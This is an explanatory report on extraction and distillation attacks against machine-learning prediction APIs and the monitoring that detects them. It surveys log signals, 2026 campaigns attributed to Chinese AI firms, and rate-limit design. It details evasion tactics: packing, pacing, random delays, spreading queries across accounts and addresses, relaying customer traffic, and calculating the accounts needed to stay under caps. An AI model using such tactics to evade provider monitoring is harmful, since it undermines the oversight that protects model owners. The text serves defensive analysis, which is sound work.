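# Evasion of traffic monitoring in attacks on machine-learning prediction APIs, and the defences against it

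## Prediction APIs, the attacks on them and the traffic a provider can see

A prediction API is a network service that returns a machine-learning model's outputs for inputs sent to it. (An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed way for one program to make requests of another.) A customer might send a photograph and get back the label "stop sign", or send a paragraph of German and get back an English translation. Companies sell access to models this way partly to keep the models secret, since the customer never receives the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. But every response reveals a little about the model, as Atli, Szyller and colleagues pointed out in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), and someone who collects enough responses can build a copy of the model or find inputs that fool it.

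Attackers need many queries to collect enough responses, and a provider can easily notice many queries from one customer. Attackers therefore disguise their traffic, and providers look for signs of an attack that remain, mainly in their request logs.

### One request, from key to log

To use a hosted language model, a developer opens an account, usually with an email address and a payment card, and creates a key, a secret string that their software attaches to every request. The software sends an input over the internet from a machine with a numerical address (an IP address). The provider's server uses the key to find the account and checks it against its rate limit, a cap on how much one account, key or address may send in a given time. The server then runs the model, returns the output and writes a record.

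AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud division, gives an example of such a record. It includes the account number, the identifier of the access key, the time to the second, the source address, the name and version of the client software, the model, a request number and some details of the encrypted connection, but not the prompt or the answer. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a second record, which includes the prompt, the answer and the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in each, but has no field for the source address. An analyst who wants to know both what somebody asked and where the request came from has to match the two records by request number, account and time.

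Customers often lack one of the two records. AWS offers the record with the text on only one of the two services these pages describe, and leaves it off until the customer turns it on. On the other service, the customer also has to turn on the logging of model requests and pay for it.

These are the customer's copies. The company that runs the service handles text, account and address together, but can review them only for as long as it keeps them. OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and the results of its automatic classifiers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law or the protection of its services requires it, and lets approved customers exclude their content. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a stricter rule, under which the company kept all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, starting on 9 June 2026.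 Anthropic argued that it had to analyse activity across multiple requests to find sophisticated misuse. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement within three months under pressure from business customers. Retention matters because the two attacks described next rarely show in a single request.

### Why the attacks need so many queries

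Model extraction is the use of a model's answers to copy it or some of its abilities. Atli and colleagues reproduced a well-known version of the attack on image classifiers. They sent 100,000 photographs from a public collection to the target model, then trained a second model on the photographs and the answers. The copy of a traffic-sign classifier was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the original, even though the collection had no traffic-sign categories. The copy of a model that graded eye disease from retina scans did much worse, at 53.5% compared with the original's 71.1%.

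The attack needs many queries because each answer provides only one training example, and a single label rules out very few of the models that could have produced it. Atli and colleagues also found that the copy was worse when the queries were less varied, and when the API returned only the top label, which carries less information than a probability for every class. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, says in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that attackers cannot make an exact copy. They instead aim for a model that performs about as well.

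With language models, the usual method is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Plenty of distillation is legitimate. Developers use it to shrink their own models, and some sell distillation tools to customers. It counts as extraction when the provider has not permitted it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. CNAS considers that small compared with the campaigns that American providers reported in 2026. (A campaign is all the queries one operator sends for one attack, however many accounts or addresses the operator uses.) Some campaigns also use the stronger model to clean training data or to grade the weaker model's attempts.

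Model extraction is hard to spot because the individual queries look ordinary. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) lists the kinds of text that published extraction methods send. These are encyclopedia-like passages, reading-comprehension questions and questions about medicine, any of which a student could have typed. Any trace of the attack lies in the mix of topics and phrasings over many queries.

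A query-based adversarial attack has a different aim and leaves a different trail. The attacker repeatedly queries a model with small variations of an input until the model misclassifies one. In the standard notation, the attacker has an input *x*, which the model *f* labels correctly, and wants an *x′* such that

*d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε* and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*),

where *d* measures the difference between the two inputs and *ε* is small enough that a person would still give both the same label. Somebody holding the model could calculate which change to the pixels pushes the answer furthest. Through an API that returns only labels the attacker cannot do that calculation, and has to estimate the direction by trying many points close to the current one, taking a small step, and trying again.

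*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that, on small colour images, one attack of this type needed an average of 14,720 queries to produce an adversarial image, and another needed 325,200. Because each step of the attack is short, successive queries are very similar. A stateful detector, which stores past queries and compares new ones with them, can exploit this similarity.

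Query counts have since fallen, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST. Spread evenly over a day, 1,000 queries is less than one a minute. Plenty of legitimate software exceeds that rate, so a provider who watches only for heavy use would miss the attack. Other attacks need no series of trial queries to the target, because the attacker finds an input that fools a substitute model offline and then tries it on the real one. Monitoring can detect little of this unless the attacker built the substitute by querying the target. Relatedly, NIST describes model extraction as often a step towards other attacks.

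### Four kinds of signal

In its work on the distillation of American models by Chinese companies, CNAS sorts the evidence about a request into four kinds of signal, which apply to any prediction API. The last column of the table is about relays, which are services that forward other people's requests to a model through accounts the services control.

| Signal | What it covers | What a relay does to it |
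|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the requester asks for, and what the model returns | Leaves it visible, since the request must reach the model |
| Identity | Key, email, billing address, payment method, age of the account | Puts its own or somebody else's account in front of the real customer |
| Network | Source address, whether it is corporate or residential, whether it fits the account's registered country | Substitutes other addresses |
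| Behavioural | Volume over time, the same templates across many accounts, a quick switch to a newly released model | Mixes the campaign with unrelated customers' requests |

Most of these correspond directly to fields in a log record. CNAS's list does not include client software and connection details, which are closest to the network signals. These details are useful for linkage, which means tying accounts to one operator through payment, network, device or request metadata.

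Which company can see these signals depends on who runs the service. A developer that serves its own model can see all four. If a customer reaches the model through a cloud company, the cloud company sees them and the developer may see little or nothing. AWS, for example, promises its customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers. If an attacker splits a campaign among several such hosts, each host sees only part of it.

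Prompts, in the first row of the table, are the one thing a relay cannot hide from the provider. But the provider can no longer link a prompt to an account, an origin or the sender's other prompts. Each prompt then looks like an ordinary question, and Liu and colleagues found such questions very hard to judge individually.

### Three tactics and what they weaken

An operator who expects monitoring can change how the queries arrive without changing what they ask.

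Packing puts several inputs into one request, and pacing keeps the request rate below the level that would raise an alarm. Both weaken volume as a behavioural signal. Packing doesn't change the number of tokens, which the provider already counts for billing, and pacing slows the attack.

Random delays weaken another behavioural signal, the regular timing of automated requests. The provider still has a record of the text of each request and the total number sent over a week.

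Spreading traffic over many addresses weakens the network signal. Spreading it over many accounts weakens both the identity and behavioural signals, because each account shows only a small part of the campaign. Colluding accounts are accounts that look separate but carry parts of the same campaign. The attacker has to obtain these accounts, and their payments, registration details and software may reveal that they are linked.

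NIST warns that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get round both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries, and advises caution in relying on either. The warning is fair, but it does not address how much time, how much money or how many accounts an attacker needs to do so. Much of a monitor's value comes from increasing these requirements, since an attack that takes six months may be worth little if the developer replaces the model after four.

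### Addresses and accounts

Spreading traffic over many addresses is different from spreading it over many accounts, though people often treat the two as the same. An address is where a request comes from, and an account is the customer who pays for it. Neither necessarily corresponds to one person. A university can have thousands of students behind one address, while a company with one account may send requests from servers in several countries.

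Most commercial limits apply to the account or to something larger. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute that cover a whole organisation. OpenAI sets its limits by organisation and by project, "not user level", and Mistral's *Usage limits* apply to a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's organisation. An attacker who rotates through a thousand IP addresses on one account therefore gets no more queries under these limits than from a single address. Extra keys do not help either if they draw on the same organisation's allowance. Changing addresses can still hide the common origin of several accounts, but it is of little use to an attacker with only one.

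Opening more accounts does increase an attacker's allowance. Defeating a per-identity rule by controlling many identities is called a Sybil attack, and how well it works depends on how hard identities are to obtain. In their threat model, Chen and colleagues assume that opening an account takes a payment card, a phone number or a fee, and that the provider closes an account when it detects an attack. They measure a defence by how many accounts the attacker uses up before succeeding. Anthropic also starts some new organisations on lower limits until they have a history, so a new account may carry less traffic than an established one.

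### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate measure how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of attacks, or of accounts or traffic windows containing an attack, that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless accounts or windows that it flags. Research papers usually call these the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. A traffic window is the set of queries, from one or many accounts, that a monitor evaluates together.

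Attackers are rare among customers, so whether a monitor is usable usually depends on its false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to attackers, and flags 9 of the 10 along with 3 of the 990 harmless accounts. Its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is about 0.3%. Staff have 12 alarms to investigate, and 9 are correct. If the service grows to 100,000 harmless accounts with the same 10 attackers, the same rates produce about 300 false alarms and 9 true ones, so roughly 97% of the flagged accounts are harmless.

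The unit over which a false-alarm rate is counted also matters. Liu and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.3% for their detector, counted over windows of 1,500 queries. Chen and colleagues set theirs so that 0.1% of harmless queries would raise an alarm. This is far looser despite the smaller percentage, because 1,500 harmless queries would set off an average of 1.5 alarms. If the provider closed an account at its first alarm, as their scheme allows, an honest customer could expect to lose the account after about 1,000 queries. Chen and colleagues concede that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

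## What the campaigns reported in 2026 looked like in the logs

Most published research on extraction uses simulated attackers. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published figures on campaigns that they said real operators had run against their models, and three US agencies issued an advisory on the same subject. The providers released totals and descriptions but not the logs, so the providers and agencies are the only sources for the query counts, the account counts and the names of the companies responsible.

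### The February figures

In its February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Anthropic gave no start or end dates, so outsiders can't calculate a daily rate. Even if all the exchanges took place within a single month, the average account would have sent only about 22 requests a day.

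That average covers three campaigns of very different sizes. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall average.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its accounts behaved the most obviously alike. They sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and coordinated timing, and they shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or dividing work among accounts to finish faster and keep any one account from standing out. However, the common schedule linked the accounts to each other.

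Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to the model, which made it harder for Anthropic to see that the accounts belonged together. Anthropic made the connection through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which helped Anthropic identify it. Anthropic also compared the timing of the campaign with MiniMax's public product plans.

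The text of the prompts also helped identify the campaigns, but only in large numbers. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst, which would look ordinary on its own. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

In the same month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. That is about as many queries as Atli and colleagues used to copy an image classifier, and less than 1% of the number Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. Google didn't give the number of accounts or the period, so the figure can't be turned into a rate.

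### Alibaba: 28.8 million exchanges, then 151 million

On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. In the letter, Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the operators concentrated on software engineering and on agentic reasoning, in which a model works through a task in many steps.

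In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, five times the earlier figure.

The two figures overlap, so adding them would count some traffic twice. The letter covers 45 days, 36 of which fall within the period of the September report. If both counts are right, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place by 5 June. That leaves at least 122 million for the other 56 days, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. Alibaba's traffic would then have more than tripled after the period the letter covers, which fits the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day that Anthropic reported in September. But Anthropic may also have later found traffic from May that it had missed when it wrote the letter, in which case the growth was smaller.

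The account numbers are harder to reconcile. In September Anthropic described two main pools of accounts. It put the first at nearly 5,000, gave no size for the second, and reported more than 3,500 accounts at the peak. It didn't explain how these figures relate to the 25,000 accounts in the letter. The 25,000 may be a count of every account that ever took part, including ones already closed, but that is a guess.

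Each request carried the same fixed passage of text. A provider that knows the wording can search for it, even after the attacker changes accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts had carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company. So one account may carry parts of several campaigns, and a monitor that treats every account as one customer would group them together.

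### Relayed customers

Some of the traffic in the September report came from customers of Moonshot, which sells access to its own model, Kimi. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of these customers' requests to Claude without telling them, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

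This traffic looks very different in a log from a script working through a list of prompts. The requests come from a chatbot's customers, thousands of unrelated people writing for their own purposes and at times that suit them, so the topics are as varied as any chatbot's. A test for repeated templates or narrow subject matter would find little. The provider can still notice that the accounts resemble each other, or that thousands of supposedly separate customers connect through the same network.

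Anthropic made similar claims about DeepSeek. It attributed over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to the company but did not say how many accounts were involved. Xiaomi saved its own customers' conversations and replayed them to Claude later, rather than passing requests along live. It sent over 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days of March and April. The requests were again worded by real users, but Xiaomi chose when to send them. Most of the traffic began when a free trial of Xiaomi's model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that the company had offered the trial partly to collect conversations.

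Independent relays make the logs even harder to interpret. In February Anthropic described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In September it said that MiniMax had set up its own relay through a shell company, and that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. SenseTime didn't need to send the queries in those transcripts itself. They appear in the provider's logs as ordinary questions from ordinary users, and the provider couldn't tell from them that somebody would later sell the answers.

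### Four prompts per user

The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September was much smaller. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and describes an attempt to extract the model's protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI withholds from the final answer. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that activity rose gradually until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar extraction pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation.

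The 16,000 matching prompts averaged four per user over two days. No sensible volume limit would catch a customer who sends two unusual prompts a day. The campaign was visible only because the prompts resembled each other and OpenAI compared them across users. The same users may also have sent many prompts that did not fit the pattern, which this count excludes.

OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" but left open whether all of the activity was related. If it wasn't, several groups were using the same trick at about the same time.

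### How busy each account was

The average number of queries per account per day is a rough measure of how conspicuous a typical account was, and the table gives it wherever the published figures allow. The table includes the Chinese AI company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, which according to Anthropic rotated through 273 accounts over ten days in June, mostly to have Claude clean up text that Zhipu had already harvested.

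| Traffic | Queries | Accounts | Days | Queries per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, June | over 3 million | 273 | 10 | about 1,100 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed customers | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
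| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The figure for Zhipu assumes that the 273 accounts sent all the traffic Anthropic attributed to the company in those ten days. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning pipeline, which alone would come to about 280 per account per day.

Alibaba's operators sent about 35 requests a second at their peak, a huge amount of traffic for one customer. But the average account sent only one request every 100 seconds, and even Zhipu's accounts averaged less than one a minute. Rates this low make it hard to choose a rate limit that would catch such campaigns. Their volume was high only in total, and a provider could see the total only after working out which accounts belonged together.

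Accounts in Moonshot's relay sent an average of six requests a day each, fewer than a programmer with a coding assistant may send in a few minutes. An account in Alibaba's campaign sent about 150 times as many on its busiest day. The relay also delivered far fewer exchanges in total, about 30,000 a day, although it used more accounts than Alibaba did at its peak. At six requests per account, an operator who wants millions of exchanges a day would need half a million accounts.

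These averages probably make the accounts look less active than they were. They are calculated as if every account was active every day, but providers close accounts and operators replace them. OpenAI was closing thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of linked accounts a week in 2026, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). If each of the 25,000 accounts in the June letter lasted five days, it sent about 230 requests a day, not 26. The averages also don't show how unevenly the requests were spread across accounts. A few hundred busy accounts among thousands of nearly idle ones would give the same average.

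### The agencies' advisory

In April the White House accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued then that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI gave the US government's account of the campaigns.

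The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, beginning in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

According to the agencies, the companies deliberately spread their requests over the developers' own APIs, cloud providers and aggregators (services that offer many developers' models through one connection), and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. A campaign that seems to stop in one company's logs may therefore have moved to another's. The agencies advise watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, heavy use relative to what a subscription costs, and throughput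 on the scale of a large business. All three are signs of a busy account, so they would have done little to expose the accounts in Moonshot's relay, which each sent six requests a day.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with model release dates or with Anthropic's own report. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic reported the same month that only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only company it described as trying to distil Fable was Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may know of traffic that Anthropic didn't publish, but the advisory doesn't simply confirm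 Anthropic's figures.

### Replies and objections

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, responded to accusations about Kimi K3 on 21 July. He denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its performance to original work on the architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). According to the same article, Dean Ball of OpenAI, a harsh critic of K3, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

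Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. The country's embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, after the US government accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology, China said its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes several independent researchers who also objected, pointing to the lack of evidence. Some of them also praised K3's technical innovations.

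Much of this argument is about K3 and doesn't address the traffic. Moonshot could have designed an original architecture and still sent Claude the 23 million requests that Anthropic attributes to it between May and July. Huang's denial came two months before Anthropic published that number. Even a log full of suspicious queries doesn't show how much they contributed to the resulting model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, accepts that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

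The published evidence about who sent the traffic is thin. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using source addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. Those are reasonable grounds, but outsiders can't check them. Johnson found no technical evidence in OpenAI's post for naming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to add any "for security reasons". The many articles that repeat these figures, including Just Security's, add little confirmation because they mostly draw on the same disclosures.

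The critics and the providers also disagree on what counts as wrongdoing. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to reproduce a model's capabilities in another model without authorisation. OpenAI's definition of "adversarial distillation" is broader. It covers systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs to help train or improve another model, without requiring large scale or secrecy. Under both definitions, the provider decides what is authorised. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so even an engineer there who only wants help with a bug is an unauthorised user.

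Anthropic presents its totals as the scale of "distillation attacks" without separating the exchanges that became training data from the rest. It says that Alibaba also used Claude to build internal infrastructure and research model architectures, and that Zhipu used it to write and grade tasks. The 151 million figure is therefore best read as an estimate of the traffic that Alibaba's operators sent, and as an upper bound on how much of it they could have trained on.

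When Anthropic made its first accusations, Fortune (2026) treated the line between theft and standard industry practice as an open question. American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, and Just Security acknowledges that this invites an obvious charge of hypocrisy. The accusers also had something to gain. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. By June it was asking the government for protection against Alibaba while investors weighed its planned share listing, and Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) asked how well the company could defend its lead. OpenAI had made its case to lawmakers in February. In a memo described in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride"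 on American models. It also said that other Chinese developers and university labs were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors, which describes how their queries could be useful, not what anyone did with the answers.

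## Setting volume limits and counting batched requests

Volume limits are often the first defence a provider sets up, because the server needs little more than a counter for each customer. OpenAI says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its servers. A limit that keeps access fair and manages load well may still barely hinder an attack campaign, depending on the period it covers and what it counts.

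### Windows and buckets

The simplest rule is a fixed window, in which the server counts each customer's requests during the day, refuses any above the limit, and resets the count to zero when the next day begins. Google's daily request quotas for its Gemini API work this way and reset at midnight Pacific time. The weakness is that a customer can use two days' quotas within minutes. Under a limit of 1,000 a day, they can send 1,000 requests just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. According to *API Gateway Rate Limiting*, a guide from Apache APISIX, an open-source project for managing API traffic, fixed windows are still common because they are simple and use little memory.

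A sliding window never resets. Scrimba's tutorial *Sliding window algorithms* explains that the server records the time of every accepted request and, when a new one arrives, counts those accepted within the last window length to decide whether to accept it. With a limit of 1,000 requests per 24 hours, no 24-hour period can contain more than 1,000 accepted requests, whenever it starts. This takes more memory than a fixed window, because the server stores up to 1,000 timestamps per customer instead of one number. Google applies a rolling ten-minute window to spending, with a limit of $10 on its lowest paid tier and $200 on the two tiers above it.

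The third method, the token bucket, gives each customer a store of at most *b* credits, which refills at *r* credits per second. Each request uses one credit, and the server refuses requests when none are left. (Engineers call these credits tokens, but they have nothing to do with a language model's tokens.) At the start of any period of *t* seconds the bucket holds at most *b* credits, and during the period it gains at most *rt*. Therefore

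requests accepted in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*.

On a graph of total traffic over time, a token bucket's limit is a straight line of slope *r* that starts at height *b*, and a sender who obeys the limit never crosses it. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, includes such a graph. Anthropic uses a token bucket for its API.

### Why a per-minute limit leaves a large daily total

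If the bucket holds 100 credits and refills at one per second, a customer can send at most 101 requests in one second, 160 in a minute and 86,500 in a day. Shrinking the bucket to 10 credits would stop a burst of 100 requests, but the daily maximum would fall only to 86,410.

Commercial limits are far higher. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5, or 5.76 million a day, while Alibaba's entire campaign peaked at nearly 3 million. The tier also limits output to 400,000 tokens a minute, which is stricter when answers average more than 100 tokens but still allows 576 million tokens a day. At that rate, one customer would need about 11 days to collect 6.4 billion tokens, the estimate CNAS cited for the example answers behind DeepSeek's R1.

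The tier's spend cap of $500 a month would stop this customer. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, ignoring the cost of input, $500 buys 50 million output tokens. The customer could use those up in just over two hours and would then have to wait for the next month or ask for a higher limit.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how quickly usage can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A customer who followed that advice could still go from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute in an hour and a half, so it would not hinder a campaign lasting weeks.

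### Batching and what to count

OpenAI suggests that customers who reach their request limit but still have token allowance left put several tasks into each request. Since this is normal, efficient use, a provider can't treat a request as suspicious just because it contains several tasks.

Batch services accept much larger jobs, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, as many queries as Atli and colleagues needed to copy an image classifier. A counter that registered only submissions would record the batch as one event. Anthropic counts every request in the batch towards a limit on the customer's queue, which ranges from 200,000 to 500,000 requests depending on the tier. OpenAI and Google instead limit the number of tokens waiting in the queue. Google's limit for its Gemini 3.1 Pro preview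 model is 5 million tokens on the lowest paid tier and 1 billion on the highest. Customers can also reach Gemini models through Google Cloud, which in late 2025 had no predefined quota for batch jobs and ran them on a large shared pool of machines.

A queue limit doesn't cap daily volume, because the customer can refill the queue as jobs finish. A queue of 200,000 requests allows 200,000 a day if it clears once a day, and 4.8 million if it clears every hour. All three companies also exclude batch jobs from their limits on ordinary requests, so a provider has to add batch and ordinary requests together to know how much a customer has sent.

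The next table shows each possible count when a customer sends 10,000 questions of 200 tokens each and receives answers of 300 tokens each.

| How the questions arrive | Requests | Inputs | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 million | 3 million |
| 50 to a request | 200 | 10,000 | 2 million | 3 million |
| In one batch job | 1 submission | 10,000 | 2 million | 3 million |

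For an image classifier, it makes sense to count images rather than requests, because the attacker gets one label per image however many are sent together. Inputs are easy to count when the customer submits them as a list. But if someone writes 50 questions into one long prompt, the server receives a single text and would have to work out where each question ends.

Counting tokens requires no such interpretation, so batching affects token counts the least. It can still lower them, because fifty questions that share one set of instructions use fewer input tokens than fifty requests that each repeat the instructions.

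The counter behind a rate limit can also omit some tokens. Anthropic's default input limits exclude most text read from a cache, which is a stored copy of material that the customer sends repeatedly. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% come from the cache. Anthropic still charges for cached text, though at a lower price, so billing records are a better basis for monitoring than the rate-limit counter. Counting output tokens avoids the problem, and in distillation the outputs are usually what the operator wants. But if a campaign has the model grade other answers, the grades may be only a few tokens long, and most of the volume is then in the input.

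### How many accounts a cap requires

If each account may send at most *c* queries a day, it can send at most *cT* in *T* days. An operator who needs *N* queries in that time therefore needs at least

*N* / (*cT*) accounts.

Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over the 92 days from May to July. That volume would require about 1,640 accounts if each were capped at 1,000 exchanges a day, and about 16,400 if the cap were 100. The table repeats this calculation for some of the other attacks described earlier. The periods in its last two rows are only illustrative.

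| Attack | Queries | Days | Accounts at 1,000 a day | At 100 a day | At 10 a day | Accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 92 | 1,640 | 16,400 | 164,000 | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Zhipu, June | 3 million | 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 273 |
| Moonshot's relayed customers | 300,000 | 10 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 | 5,380 |
| Copying an image classifier | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | – |
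| Finding one adversarial image | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | – |

A daily cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would hardly have affected Alibaba, whose accounts averaged about 860 each on the busiest day. A cap of 100 would have been a real burden, because the operators would have needed nearly 30,000 accounts that day. But Anthropic reported in its June letter that the same operators controlled almost 25,000 accounts, so they could evidently obtain roughly that many. Whether the lower cap would have deterred them depends on the price of an extra account.

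The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that every account sends its full daily cap of queries until the campaign ends. If the provider closes accounts after an average of *L* days, each delivers at most *cL* queries on average, and the operator needs at least *N*/(*cL*) accounts. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day and an average life of five days, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts rather than 1,640. Closing accounts twice as fast doubles this total, as halving the cap would, but it doesn't slow down honest customers, except those whose accounts the provider closes by mistake.

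Caps are least effective against the smallest attacks and against relays. Under a cap of 100 queries a day, a single account could finish a 1,000-query search for an adversarial image in ten days. Moonshot's relay averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, so even a cap of 10 would not have affected the average account. A cap of five would have made the service useless to most customers, yet the relay would have needed only 6,000 accounts to handle the same traffic, 620 more than it had. Some of its accounts were presumably busier than average and would have reached the cap first, but the operator could have moved their excess requests to less busy accounts.

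Six requests a day is also about what an ordinary user sends. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, mixed simulated extraction campaigns into real conversations from a consumer chatbot and gave each of 50 colluding accounts the volume of a typical user, about 33 queries a week. Monitors that judged each account separately caught essentially none of the campaigns. The study included only users who sent at least ten queries in the week. API customers probably send more queries than these users, which would make a relay's accounts stand out even less.

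### The cost to heavy users

A company using a model to sort a million old customer emails, one per request, would need almost three years under a cap of 1,000 requests a day and 27 years under a cap of 100. Providers make their money from such customers, so they publish limits thousands of times higher than the caps in the table.

Atli and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, argued that charging customers upfront for more than 100,000 queries could make a Sybil attack uneconomic but would restrict the service to people who can afford the charge. They concluded that rate limits and customer authentication make a service less useful to honest customers and only slow extraction down. They may have understated the value of delay. With 3,500 accounts and a cap of 100 exchanges per account per day, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have taken 431 days, long enough for the model to have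 been replaced several times at the 2026 rate of releases. Delay is a much weaker defence against the attack that Atli and colleagues studied, which needed only 100,000 queries. Ten accounts could have sent those in 100 days under the same cap.

A provider can avoid restricting heavy users by setting a low default limit and raising it for customers it knows. Anthropic and Google both let customers request higher limits. However, accounts with raised limits are more valuable to steal. Anthropic found that the proxy services that resell access to Claude often use stolen credentials belonging to legitimate companies, and anyone using a stolen key gets its owner's limit. The provider can then detect the theft only by a change from the owner's usual traffic, though the owner may notice a higher bill.

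### Monthly budgets and limits for new accounts

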